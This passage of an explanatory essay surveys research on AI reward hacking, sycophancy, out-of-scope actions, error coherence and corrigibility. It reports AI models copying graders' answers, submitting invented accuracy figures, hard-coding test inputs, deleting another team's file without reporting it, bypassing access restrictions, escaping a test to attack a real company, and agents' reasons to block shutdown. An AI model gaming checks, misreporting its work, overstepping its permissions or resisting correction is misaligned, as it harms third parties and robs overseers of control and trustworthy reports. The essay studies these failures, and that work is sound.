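Some of this was cheating. One agent's "compiler" was a 2,900-line lookup table of the test inputs. But an agent that writes every feature in good faith and then fails to make them work together produces the same kind of gap, so Zhao and colleagues go too far in treating any gap as gaming. A smaller gap in a stronger model may only mean that it programs better.

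*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave thirteen models tasks that they could finish either honestly or by a shortcut, and recorded which they did. The tasks included processing data and analysing logs, and the models did them one at a time or in chains of up to seven. In one run, OpenAI's o3 had to search a 50-megabyte log for certain entries, but it came across a file with the grader's answers and copied them, which took two steps instead of about eight. In another, DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the program that would check its work, found that it never opened the trained model, and submitted an empty model file along with invented accuracy figures.

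Exploit rates ranged from 0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3 had a rate of 0.6 percent. The two DeepSeek rates match 25 exploits and 1 exploit in 180 tasks, the total that the study's design implies. DeepSeek built both models from the same base model, which has 671 billion parameters. It then trained V3 mainly on example answers and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning from the start.

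The difference appeared in all four families of tasks, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Thaman points out that the two models differ in everything DeepSeek did after the shared stage, so reinforcement learning, though the obvious candidate, may not be the cause. Reinforcement learning also doesn't always lead to a high rate, since Anthropic uses it too.

### Games, everyday tasks and security tests

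In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted shortcuts in text games so that a program could record each use of one without anyone having to interpret the agent's behaviour. The models had access to a small file system while they played. In some games, it contained a hidden file with the solution, or game code with a bug. In two-player games, the model could find its opponent's instructions or a file that let it add to those instructions.

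The next table shows five of the twelve models. The first four columns of figures give the percentage of three-game series in which the model used the shortcut at least once, and the last column gives its average win rate in games where it did not use it.

| Model | Read the solution | Exploited the bug | Read opponent's instructions | Added to opponent's instructions | Honest wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
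| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 28 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 52.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8 | 36 | 0 | 0 | 58.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 10 | 28 | 60 | 5.7 | 56.9 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 56.3 | 32 | 25.7 | 0 | 50.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0 | 36 | 0 | 0 | 39.6 |

How often a model used one shortcut does little to predict how often it used another. GLM-5.1 read its opponent's instructions in 60 percent of series but rarely tampered with them, while Grok 4.1 Fast read the hidden solution more often than it did either. Averaged over the four shortcuts, the twelve models' rates ranged from 8.5 to 28.5 percent. The correlation between these averages and the honest win rate, a rough measure of skill, is 0.33, and it drops to about 0.08 without Gemma, the weakest player. These games therefore give no good reason to expect a stronger model to hack either more or less.

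Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker's reward hacking benchmark covers 20 models and 25 scenarios, the widest range for everyday office and programming work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

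OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the seven lowest rates. Newer models often cheated less than their predecessors. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1 percent of runs and Opus 5.5 in 4.1 percent, while Google's Gemini 4 models ranged from 8.0 to 19.5 percent, far below Gemini 3.8 Flash. Small differences mean little, because the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent.

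Security tests look less reassuring. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has models break into simulated computer systems under rules that limit which systems they may attack. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model broke the rules in some runs, and more capable models did not clearly do so more or less often. AISI concludes that this behaviour depends substantially on the details of how developers train a model, not just on its raw ability. The measured rates of cheating are minimums, because the language model AISI used to detect it may have missed some cases. AISI also reports that cheating seriously disrupted an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an independent testing organization.

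The rate of unsanctioned behavior can rise or fall across one company's series of models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra attacked forbidden targets more often than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did. Language models simulated all the targets, and the testers had turned off the filters that normally block such attacks.

Palisade Research, another AI safety group, found similar behavior in an earlier chess test. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes how Palisade told models to beat Stockfish, a chess program far too strong for them. The older o1-preview tried to cheat in 36 percent of its games, while the newer o3 cheated in 88 percent, for instance by editing the file that stored the board. o3 never won a game fairly.

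### Reconciling these results with the fixed-proxy experiments

Reward hacking can fall from one model to the next even if the same flaw does more harm under stronger optimization, as it did in experiments. Developers may have corrected the rewards before training the stronger model. The stronger model may also be able to pass the test easily without cheating, or it may cheat less often but do more damage when it does. Some of these explanations have better evidence than others.

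Experimental evidence suggests that repairs can work. Thaman closed off some of the shortcuts, for example by removing the file with the grader's answers, and exploits fell by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7 percent, which implies a drop from about 6.5 to 0.8 percent. The models completed no fewer tasks correctly. The faulty tests in *EvilGenie* show the same effect in reverse. But both studies changed the tasks given to finished models, not the rewards used to train them. Benchmark results don't show what rewards a developer used, so they can't establish that repairs caused the decline among Anthropic's models. Better reasoning, other training changes or easier tests relative to the models' ability might also have caused it.

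One part of *SpecBench* holds both the model and the tests fixed, and its results look more like those of the fixed-proxy experiments. Zhao and colleagues let each agent revise its software repeatedly and measured the gap after every step. More steps did not remove the gap. With two of the three search methods, the typical gap grew late in the search, and the worst cases often got worse.

The gap can grow even while the software improves. If the visible pass rate rises from 60 to 100 percent and the hidden one rises from 50 to 60, the gap widens from 10 to 40 points. This is overstated gain, the mildest result in the mathematical models. Once the visible rate reaches 100 percent, the gap can grow only if the hidden rate falls. Most agents ended close to 100 percent, so some decline late in the search is plausible, but the gap alone isn't enough to confirm it.

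The most direct evidence comes from tests that vary task difficulty. Roth and colleagues made three puzzles harder in five steps while keeping the shortcuts the same. They allowed fewer guesses in Wordle, added disks to the Tower of Hanoi and shuffled a sliding puzzle more thoroughly. For most of the five models and most of the puzzles, the hacking rate rose at each step. Thaman likewise found that models with hacking rates near zero cheated more on harder versions of the tasks.

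A change in task difficulty could create a false trend in cheating rates. Suppose that every model cheats on 2 percent of the tasks it can solve and on 30 percent of those it can't. A weak model that can solve half of a benchmark will cheat on 16 percent of it. A strong model that can solve 95 percent will cheat on 3.4 percent, even though its tendencies are the same. If the strong model is then tested on a harder benchmark and can solve only half of it, its rate will rise to 16 percent. Gabor and colleagues say they can't rule out such a shift to harder tasks in their own results.

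Difficulty doesn't fully explain why some models cheated more than others. GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.1 Fast won about equally often when they played fairly, yet GPT-5.4 never read the hidden solution, while Grok 4.1 Fast read it in more than half of its series. A better comparison would give each model tasks it can solve honestly about half the time. If stronger models still cheated less, training would be the more likely cause.

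### Rate and severity

A rate is the share of runs in which something goes wrong, and severity is how much harm each case does. Suppose one agent cheats in 10 percent of runs and each case costs $10 to fix, while another cheats in 1 percent and each case costs $10,000. The first agent's cheating costs an average of $1 per run and the second's costs $100, but the second agent would look better in a table of cheating rates.

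AISI argues that harm may grow even if the rate of cheating stays the same, because more capable models may find ways to cheat that do more damage and are harder to detect. The argument is reasonable, but AISI's rates don't measure harm. To test the argument, researchers would have to grade the harm in each case and compare models of different ability.

There is better evidence that low overall rates can obscure severe cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems that belonged to other organizations. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious, so the rate was about one in 120 million. But most of those transcripts gave the model no opportunity to do anything similar. Anthropic had found three of the four cases among about 141,000 security-test transcripts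 in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. That is about one in 47,000, more than 2,000 times the overall rate.

Anthropic's partner had told the models in these tests that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake made this untrue. A model that attacks what it believes is a practice target may be doing what its testers asked, so the harm to outsiders is a poor measure of how wrong the models' goals were.

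That excuse is weaker for Claude Mythos 5. AISI gave it a similar challenge with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the test's intended scope and affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs. It did not do so in the other 34, which raises the separate question of whether such errors are consistent or random.

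In July 2026, according to Faisal, OpenAI agents escaped from a security test that should have kept them offline and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer. This is much closer to reward hacking, because the agents were pursuing the score. A tally of incidents would still give it the same weight as a deleted file.

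Most reported misbehaviour is far milder. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 complaints about AI agents from public posts. A language model rated 79 percent of them negligible or minor and 3.4 percent severe. Nobody has verified the reports, and people are more likely to post about dramatic failures, so these shares can't be read as probabilities.

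How often an agent cheats also depends on the agents around it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that could see one another's work. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone cheated 94 percent of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. A low cheating rate for a single agent may therefore be a poor predictor of how often agents cheat in a team.

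### The over-flattering GPT-4o update

Benchmarks record a model's behaviour but not the reward used to train it. OpenAI has described both for one well-known failure. In late April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and users soon noticed that the model praised almost anything they wrote. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that the new version also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

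OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, each with its own weight. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. A thumbs-down often does mean that something went wrong, but people also tend to reward agreement. OpenAI believes that this signal, together with other changes in the update, weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. In Pan and colleagues' classification, the reward contained reasonable goals with the wrong weights.

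OpenAI's automated tests of the update gave good results, and a trial with a small number of users suggested that people liked the new version. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery among its release checks, and it released the update because of the other results.

The user trial was badly suited to catching this error because it measured whether people liked the answers, much as the new reward signal did. Flattery would improve the results of both, which engineers would call a common-cause failure. The expert testers were a more independent check, and they were the ones who noticed something.

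OpenAI completed the release on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday it could see that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday the company began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

The incident is good evidence that a change in the reward can make a released model worse while the developer's measurements improve. It also confirms that rewards change between versions, as the repair explanation assumes, though this change was for the worse. It doesn't show that the harm grows with optimization pressure or capability, because OpenAI changed the proxy and did not publish a series of models trained increasingly hard on the same one. The decline was abrupt for users because OpenAI replaced one version with another within two days, so the abruptness isn't evidence of a phase transition. Since OpenAI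 made several changes at once, nobody outside the company can say how much of the flattery came from the thumbs ratings.

### Unintended actions on real websites

The errors in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) are harder to trace to a reward. Anthropic sorts them into four kinds:

- Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
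- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
- It worked around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token.
- It used link-shortening services to get around limits in the tool it had for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, and the behaviour much less severe than the break-ins it had reported in July and September. According to a Korean summary of the report, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), the cases described in detail arose during ordinary work such as web searches, scientific analysis and filling in forms. In most of them, Claude couldn't finish a task as given and worked around the obstacle instead of stopping, a pattern Anthropic calls persistence.

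The reported actions are what we would expect if training had rewarded finishing tasks more reliably than respecting restrictions. They don't confirm that explanation, because we can't tell from them which rewards produced them. Anthropic also thinks some cases might not have happened if the tasks had stated more clearly which sites and actions were allowed. If so, part of the fault lay in the instructions people wrote, not in a goal the model had learned. The two explanations can both be true, and Anthropic accepts that vague instructions are common in real use.

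The cases also don't show that greater capability was responsible, because they are sorted by type of action and don't compare weaker models with stronger ones. Anthropic has since switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it has checked its security and monitoring. This prevents a repeat in those tests, whatever the cause, but it wouldn't correct an error in the model's goal.

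## Whether capable models fail consistently or at random

Claude Mythos 5 went out of scope in nine runs of AISI's test. If these were random errors, they resemble independent part failures, and comparing several runs would expose most of them. If they came from a consistent tendency to pursue the wrong goal, every copy of the model has that tendency, as in a common-cause failure.

Yudkowsky's argument about smiling faces assumes that an AI consistently pursues the same goal. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) questioned that assumption because humans, apparently the smartest creatures on Earth, are still "a hot mess", with inconsistent behaviour and changing objectives. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), including Sohl-Dickstein, tested the idea on language models in *The Hot Mess of AI* by measuring how much of the models' error is random.

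### Bias, variance and voting

The study uses a standard statistical split:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the target, and variance is how widely its answers scatter around that average. Hägele and colleagues define *error-incoherence* as the variance summed over all questions, divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model repeats its mistakes exactly and 1 if its mistakes are all inconsistent. Because it is a share of the total error, it can rise while the model makes fewer errors.

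Suppose two models answer 100 yes/no questions. Model A has a 20 percent chance of getting each question wrong. Model B is always right on 75 questions and has an 80 percent chance of getting each of the other 25 wrong. Both get 20 percent of their answers wrong on average. If a wrong answer counts as 1 and a right one as 0, a question with error rate w has a squared bias of w² and a variance of w(1 − w).

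| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Squared bias | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Variance | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Total error | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Error-incoherence | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Wrong after a majority vote of 5 answers | 5.8% | 23.6% |
| Wrong after a majority vote of 25 answers | 0.04% | 25.0% |

Voting removes nearly all of model A's errors but makes model B worse, because the wrong answer usually wins the vote on B's 25 bad questions. Averaging the answers as numbers would not make B worse, but B's squared error could not fall below 0.16.

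### What the study found

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and open Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks were science questions (GPQA), general-knowledge questions (MMLU), repairs to real software checked by unit tests (SWE-bench), and questions about behaviour relevant to AI risk, such as how a model responds to being disconnected. They collected at least 30 answers per question. For GPQA and MMLU, they used ten sets of example questions in the prompt and took three answers with each set.

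They first sorted questions by how long the models reasoned about them, and found that randomness accounted for a larger share of the error when the reasoning was longer. They report this for every task and leading model, although their charts for the multiple-choice safety questions leave out sets with no noticeable trend.

Models reason longer about harder questions, so Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question. The longer half of the attempts was about as accurate as the shorter half, but its errors were considerably more random. However, raising the reasoning budget, a setting that lets a model think for longer, slightly reduced the random share of errors for every model except Sonnet 4.

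Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on both easy and hard questions. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions but more random on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions is noisy. Bias fell at a similar rate at every difficulty level, but variance fell much more slowly on hard questions. Google's Gemma 3 models showed the same pattern on MMLU, but the errors of Meta's Llama 3 models did not become more random with size on hard questions.

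In a more artificial experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate an optimizer, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As network size increased from 47,000 to 5 million parameters, bias (consistent error) fell much faster than variance (inconsistent error), meaning the networks learned the correct goal before they could reach it reliably.

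Hägele and colleagues took 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. As the theory predicts, variance fell in inverse proportion to group size and bias stayed the same. They add that such averaging is often impractical for an agent acting in the world, because it can't reset the world and try again.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. In their blog post's example, an AI intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down. They also conclude that research on reward hacking and misspecified goals becomes relatively more important. If models are unlikely to pursue stable goals of their own, the main consistent errors left are those that developers train into them.

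### Whether larger models are more erratic

Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, reanalysed the data from Hägele and colleagues' study and objected to how it splits error into bias and variance. For multiple-choice questions, the main version of the split uses KL divergence and takes a geometric mean as the average answer. When each answer is a single letter, that mean lies almost entirely on the model's most common answer. If that answer is correct, the measured bias is almost zero and all the remaining error counts as variance.

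Graham and colleagues made up sets of nine answers to show the effect. The last column below gives the Brier score, a squared-error measure that uses an ordinary average, for the same answers.

| Correct answers | Wrong answers | Error-incoherence (KL) | Error-incoherence (Brier) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 1.000 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 3 of one kind, 2 of another | 0.997 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 3 of one kind, 3 of another | 0.940 | 0.50 |
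| 1 | 8 of one kind | 0.125 | 0.11 |

A model that is right eight times out of nine therefore scores as more incoherent than one that answers at random. The KL version exaggerates this effect, but the Brier version puts the four cases in the same order, so switching to it would not remove the problem. Hägele and colleagues found similar trends with both.

The problem affects how the KL measure changes with model size. Graham and colleagues show that the measure is roughly the number of answers that differ from the model's usual answer, divided by the number that are wrong. Suppose a weak model always gives the same wrong answer on 50 of 100 questions, and on the other 50 is usually right but errs 20 percent of the time. Of its 100 answers, 60 are wrong and 10 differ from its usual answer, so the measure is about 17 percent. A stronger model always gives the same wrong answer on 10 questions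 and errs 10 percent of the time on the other 90. It gives 19 wrong answers, 9 of which differ from its usual answer, so the measure rises to about 47 percent even though the stronger model changes its answer slightly less often.

Graham and colleagues then applied four other measures to the real data, including how often two answers to the same question disagree. All four fell from the smallest to the largest model in all three families, both on the hardest fifth of MMLU and on GPQA. Larger models in these families were therefore less erratic, although in some cases randomness made up a larger share of their error as total error shrank.

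RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, had already complained that the abstract stressed the few results in which larger models looked less coherent. Sohl-Dickstein replied that the balance depends on how one weighs the experiments, since two of the three settings in the paper's summary chart show incoherence rising with intelligence. One is the imitation optimizer. The other is a survey in which 11 people ranked animals, humans, organizations and AI models by intelligence or by coherence, so it is evidence of people's impressions.

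The result on reasoning length has held up better, but its cause is uncertain. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that on many questions, a long argument can plausibly support more of the answer options than a short one. The randomness in the errors would then come from the questions, not the models. Raising the reasoning budget in developers' settings made models think longer but did not make their errors more random, which fits this explanation.

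Answers can also vary for reasons other than error. A question may be ambiguous, or the model may have no preference. Graham and colleagues wrote 175 questions meant to avoid both problems, such as whether it is fine to drive after four beers, and put each one to every model 20 times. A language model then sorted the answers into incompatible positions. Leading OpenAI and Anthropic models averaged the equivalent of 1.06 positions per question. A version of GPT-4.1 that other researchers had trained to write insecure code averaged about 2.4, and gave several incompatible accounts of who it was.

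The insecure-code model gives reason not to assume that bad training makes a model consistently malicious. But it had also become worse at arithmetic, and mixing ordinary examples into the training data restored consistency in two other narrowly trained models. Graham and colleagues don't claim that a low score proves a model is coherent, and a model can be consistently wrong.

### Mistakes and wrong goals

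A student who gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question every time probably has a false belief about chemistry, and the mistake isn't evidence that the student wants something bad. RobertM raises this objection to the imitation optimizer, arguing that the small networks had a large bias because they lacked ability, and that this bias isn't evidence of what a capable system would aim for. Sohl-Dickstein answered that he expects measured trends in the parts of the error to predict the failures of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments do. That preference is reasonable if the trends concern the same kind of error as those failures, but RobertM's objection is that they concern a different kind.

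A commenter on RobertM's post offered a better defence. A highly capable system with the wrong objective would identify the action that served that objective and usually take it, so its failures should be consistent. Mostly random failures are therefore some evidence that a system is not of this kind, though the commenter called this evidence extremely weak.

Even that inference can fail when a model needs luck to reach its goal. Suppose an agent copies the grader's answers whenever it finds them, and it finds the file in 20 percent of runs. If each copied answer counts as an error, 80 percent of the agent's error is variance, as with model A. If a stronger version with the same aim searches better and finds the file in 95 percent of runs, total error rises from 0.20 to 0.95, and only 5 percent of it is variance. Mythos 5's 9 failures in 43 runs would also count as about 79 percent variance,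 but we can't tell from that figure whether its aim varied or only its opportunity.

Different causes can also produce the same score. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* separates agents that lose track of an early instruction, agents that fail to look for information they need, and agents that have the information and still choose badly. It proposes repeating the instruction just before the decision, then giving the agent a way to ask for more information. Failures that persist after both changes would point to wrong values. The post predicts that few will persist, but reports no test.

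The study also measures bias against the test's answer key, whereas a misspecified goal is a difference between the answer key and what people want. On SWE-bench, the target is to pass every unit test. An agent that made the tests pass without repairing the software would have no bias or variance, so the study could not have detected this kind of successful reward hacking.

Hägele and colleagues largely accept this limit. They divide bias into the gap between the model's average behaviour and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and the intended one. They believe the second gap was negligible in their tasks. Where it isn't negligible, they worry that it would dominate as models become more capable, because greater capability shrinks the first gap and the variance but not the second gap.

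For example, suppose the two gaps are 0.3 and 0.2 and the variance is 0.25. The squared bias is (0.3 + 0.2)² = 0.25, so half of the total error of 0.5 is random. If a stronger model closes the first gap and cuts the variance to 0.01, the total error falls to 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05, but 80 percent of it is consistent. This calculation holds the harm from misspecification fixed, but over-optimization would increase it, as it did in several of the fixed-proxy experiments.

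### The mix and the total

RobertM also asks why anyone should find a high random share reassuring. A model with a variance of one in a thousand and a bias of one in a million is almost maximally incoherent by this measure, yet it nearly always does what it aims to do. A broken model that gives the same output to every input is perfectly coherent. Sohl-Dickstein agreed about the broken model and said the measure describes the mix of errors independently of how many there are. The researchers revised the blog post to make this explicit, and the later version of the paper replaces "incoherence" with "error-incoherence". Sohl-Dickstein also conceded that parts of the blog post were sloppy.

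He still thinks mostly random failure would be much better, because misbehaviour would be less likely to stay consistent across copies of a model or over time. Some cases where errors simply add up support his view. If 1,000 copies of an agent each misstate an account by one dollar, the net error is typically about $32 (the square root of 1,000) when the directions are random, and $1,000 when they are all the same.

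Randomness helps only when errors can cancel out. If a thousand agents each have a 1 percent chance of deleting somebody's only copy of a file, they will destroy about ten files, and the agents that behaved well can't restore them. For this kind of harm, the total number of errors matters more than how many are random, and a vote helps only if it happens before anyone acts on the answer.

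## Why graceful degradation does not carry over, and what can take its place

A self-driving car that loses its camera can slow down, leave a larger gap and continue with its lidar. This works because five conditions hold:

- The loss is gradual, or comes in steps small enough to deal with one at a time.
- Someone can detect it before it becomes severe.
- Faults are independent, so the lidar is unlikely to fail along with the camera.
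- The weakened system does less harm, as a slower car does.
- The rest of the system still serves the intended purpose.

Engineers can often manage without one of these conditions. For example, a bolt may snap with no warning, but nobody gets hurt if a second bolt can carry the load until the next inspection. A wrong goal is harder to deal with because it can violate several of the conditions at once.

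### The five conditions and a wrong goal

The loss from a wrong goal is sometimes gradual. In Gao and colleagues' best-of-n experiments, the gold score declined slowly after its peak. In Pan and colleagues' traffic simulation, however, the true objective dropped sharply when the neural network reached a certain size. Developers can increase optimization pressure in small steps, but they can't assume that each step will cause only a small loss.

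Detection is a bigger problem. Reliability engineers distinguish evident failures, which operators notice in normal use, from hidden ones, which they don't. A flat spare tyre, for example, stays hidden until the driver needs it. MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), by a former risk assessor at ExxonMobil, explains that hidden failures often affect emergency equipment, such as a valve that should cut off fuel to a malfunctioning furnace. A crew can find a stuck valve by testing it, but over-optimization is harder to find because the usual test, the proxy score, improves as the outcome gets worse.

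Other tests can still reveal the error if they don't share it, as OpenAI's expert testers showed with GPT-4o. But developers can spoil a test by training on it, as Pan and colleagues warned about their detectors. Training a model to pass a test in which lying would help it rewards honesty, but it equally rewards recognizing the test and lying only elsewhere, so a visible failure may become hidden. The ExxonMobil engineer gives no measurement of how often this happens, but the risk is still a good reason to keep some tests out of training.

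Copies of a model don't fail independently, because they share its goal. Suppose an agent attempts something harmful in 1 percent of tasks, and a monitor misses 1 percent of harmful attempts. If the misses are unrelated to the attempts, harm gets through once in 10,000 tasks. If the monitor is a copy of the agent and approves of whatever the agent would do, the rate stays at one in 100. Errors that vary from run to run are partly independent, and a vote across runs can remove them. Models from different companies may also fail partly independently, although their programs made many of the same geometrical mistakes in Ron and colleagues' experiment.

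The condition that carries over best is that a weaker system does less harm. Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* argues that more capable models are more likely to deceive their developers strategically without anyone noticing, that people give them more work and access with less supervision, and that they are better at causing serious harm if they try. Without special safeguards, the post estimates, AI able to triple the speed of AI research would pose a risk about as bad as a 0.25 percent chance of an AI takeover. The estimate for AI just able to automate the research fully is 25 percent. These are one person's rough guesses, but it is plausible that the risk rises with capability.

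Weakening a system helps only if it weakens the part that pursues the wrong goal. A weaker monitor makes things worse, and a weaker model also makes more ordinary mistakes. But Redwood Research's second reason suggests a practical fallback. Operators can cut off a model's access to tools, money or the internet without knowing what is wrong with its goal, as Anthropic did when it switched off live internet access in its evaluations.

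The last condition fails inside the system. After the camera breaks, the car's lidar and brakes still serve the passengers. When the goal is wrong, every working part serves the proxy, so more reliable parts make the system produce the wrong result more reliably. The intended purpose then depends mostly on things outside the system, namely the people who run it and controls it can't change. For example, OpenAI's engineers needed only about a day to restore the previous version of GPT-4o.

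### Corrigibility

A system is *corrigible* if it lets people correct it or switch it off, and doesn't try to influence whether they do. Soares and Fallenstein describe a corrigible agent as one that reasons as if it is incomplete and possibly flawed in dangerous ways.

They argue that capable agents won't be corrigible by default. An agent that plans ahead will usually expect to achieve less of its present goal if people replace that goal, so it has a reason to prevent the change, even without anything like a fear of death. For example, if a traffic program understood that its engineers were about to stop rewarding average speed, it could predict that average speed would fall.

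A simplified case called the *shutdown problem* shows why the obvious repairs are hard. Suppose an agent expects 10 points for finishing its task and none if someone presses the off button. It gains by blocking the button. If its designers offer 12 points for being switched off, it gains by pressing the button itself or alarming someone into pressing it. If they offer 10 points, it is indifferent to being switched off, so it has no reason to disable the button or to keep it working. Stuart Armstrong's *utility indifference* method builds on this idea of matching rewards, but Soares and Fallenstein consider it only a partial solution.

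Penalizing manipulation and deception brings back the original difficulty, because the penalty needs a definition of deception and the agent then has a reason to look for deceptive acts that the definition misses. Designers could instead have the agent learn its values by watching and interacting with people. That would help with mistakes in the values, but the agent would still have a reason to protect the learning method from change, even if the method was flawed.

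This argument applies to agents that plan ahead and know that people may change them. GPT-4o had no means of stopping its withdrawal, and the parked car in the traffic simulation could not anticipate that anyone might object. For systems like these, human correction works as a fallback. Soares and Fallenstein give a reason to expect this fallback to become less dependable as systems grow more capable, which is when a wrong goal can do the most damage.

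### The dispute over high-reliability engineering

Some engineers build things that must work the first time and that nobody can repair afterwards. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wrote in 2021 that people worried about AI catastrophe were making a very foolish mistake by rejecting the safety practices of other professions. He later called for hundreds of pages of specifications with acceptable error tolerances. Steven Byrnes's *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* (2026) is partly a reply to him. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI with roughly the full range of human abilities.)

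Byrnes is an AI safety researcher who used to work at an engineering firm. Colleagues there built a sensor package for the Parker Solar Probe, which flies through the sun's outer atmosphere. They couldn't test it there, yet it worked. According to Byrnes, this kind of engineering depends on several things:

- The engineers know exactly what the device must do, for example output a measurement every few milliseconds with no more than a stated amount of noise.
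- They know the temperatures, vibrations and other conditions in which it must do it.
- They have models that predict the performance of the whole device from the properties of its parts, including what happens when parts fail.
- Their tests produce detailed measurements to compare with those models, and not just a pass or a fail.

General AI fails at the first item. Suppose someone wants an AI to build an enormously valuable company, as Jeff Bezos did. In 1994 nobody could have specified how to run a modern cloud computing business, because none existed. Such an AI would be valuable because it found things to do that nobody had thought of.

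Byrnes still regards methods like these as the bare minimum, because an AI that could take power irreversibly also has to work the first time. He expects the specification would have to describe the AI's motives more than its actions, and he says nobody yet knows how to write or test one.

Byrnes argues that specifying only what the AI must not do, such as break the law, would not be enough, because a capable agent will find loopholes in the letter of any list. If the agent could be relied on to follow the spirit of the list, the single rule "Don't do bad things" would work as well as that rule plus 300 more pages.

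One commenter on the post recommended the hazard-based methods of Nancy Leveson, who helped conduct the experiment with 27 programs. Engineers using these methods start from the outcomes they want to prevent and work back to the system states in which those outcomes are possible. If lightning must never strike a device, being outdoors in a thunderstorm is a state to design against. For the agent that maintains an electricity grid's software, a dangerous state might be one in which it can change a safety limit without a person's approval.

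This avoids part of Byrnes's objection, because a lock on the safety limits doesn't require the agent to respect the spirit of a rule. But people must still foresee the dangerous states, and nobody foresaw that Bird and Layzell's search would turn a circuit board into a radio.

Another commenter proposed aiming for high reliability in narrow tasks, such as 99.99 percent resistance to certain attacks in a single use of a model. Byrnes compared this to engineering a car for a warm, dry indoor track at under 10 km/h, then driving it fast in cold rain. He distinguished reliability, which means doing a particular thing in a particular situation almost every time, from robustness, which means coping when the situation changes. Even if the situation stays the same, an attacker who makes 7,000 independent attempts has about an even chance of beating 99.99 percent resistance at least once.

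Another suggestion was that if 99.9 percent of the AI systems in a data centre are well behaved, people might combine the systems into a dependable organization, as they already do with unreliable parts and employees. This works if the faults in the other 0.1 percent are unrelated. But if every system has the same fault and new conditions trigger it, the bad share can go from 0.1 percent to 100 percent at once.

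Byrnes also points to changed conditions in answering people who expect AI to improve gradually, leaving time for trial and error. If physicists feared that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, testing one a tenth as powerful, then one a fifth as powerful, and so on, wouldn't help them. Small steps are useful when the early failures are survivable and resemble the later ones. That is often true of software products, but may not be true of an agent that gains its first real chance to escape control.

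Byrnes makes a strong case about autonomous general agents. His critics are more convincing about AI with a fixed job in known conditions, where developers already write long specifications of how a chatbot should behave. A company that limits its AI to narrow work could therefore keep more of the old engineering methods, but it would give up the open-ended work that Byrnes expects to be worth the most. He thinks the economic pressure to build AI for that work is immense.

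### Quantilizers

If harder search turns a small error into serious harm, designers can limit the search while the error remains. Under Goldilocks' law, some moderate amount of optimization helps, but the law doesn't specify how much. A *quantilizer*, which Jessica Taylor of MIRI proposed in 2015, comes with a numerical guarantee. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes it as a method that ranks the actions in a base distribution by their proxy scores, then picks one at random from the top few percent. The base distribution might contain the actions a person would be likely to take.

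Suppose that people doing some job choose a disastrous action once in 100,000 times. A quantilizer that picks at random from the top-scoring 1 percent of their actions chooses among 1,000 of every 100,000. Even if the disastrous action is always among those 1,000, the quantilizer picks it only once in 1,000 times, so expected harm rises at most 100-fold. A maximizer would choose the disastrous action every time if it had the highest score.

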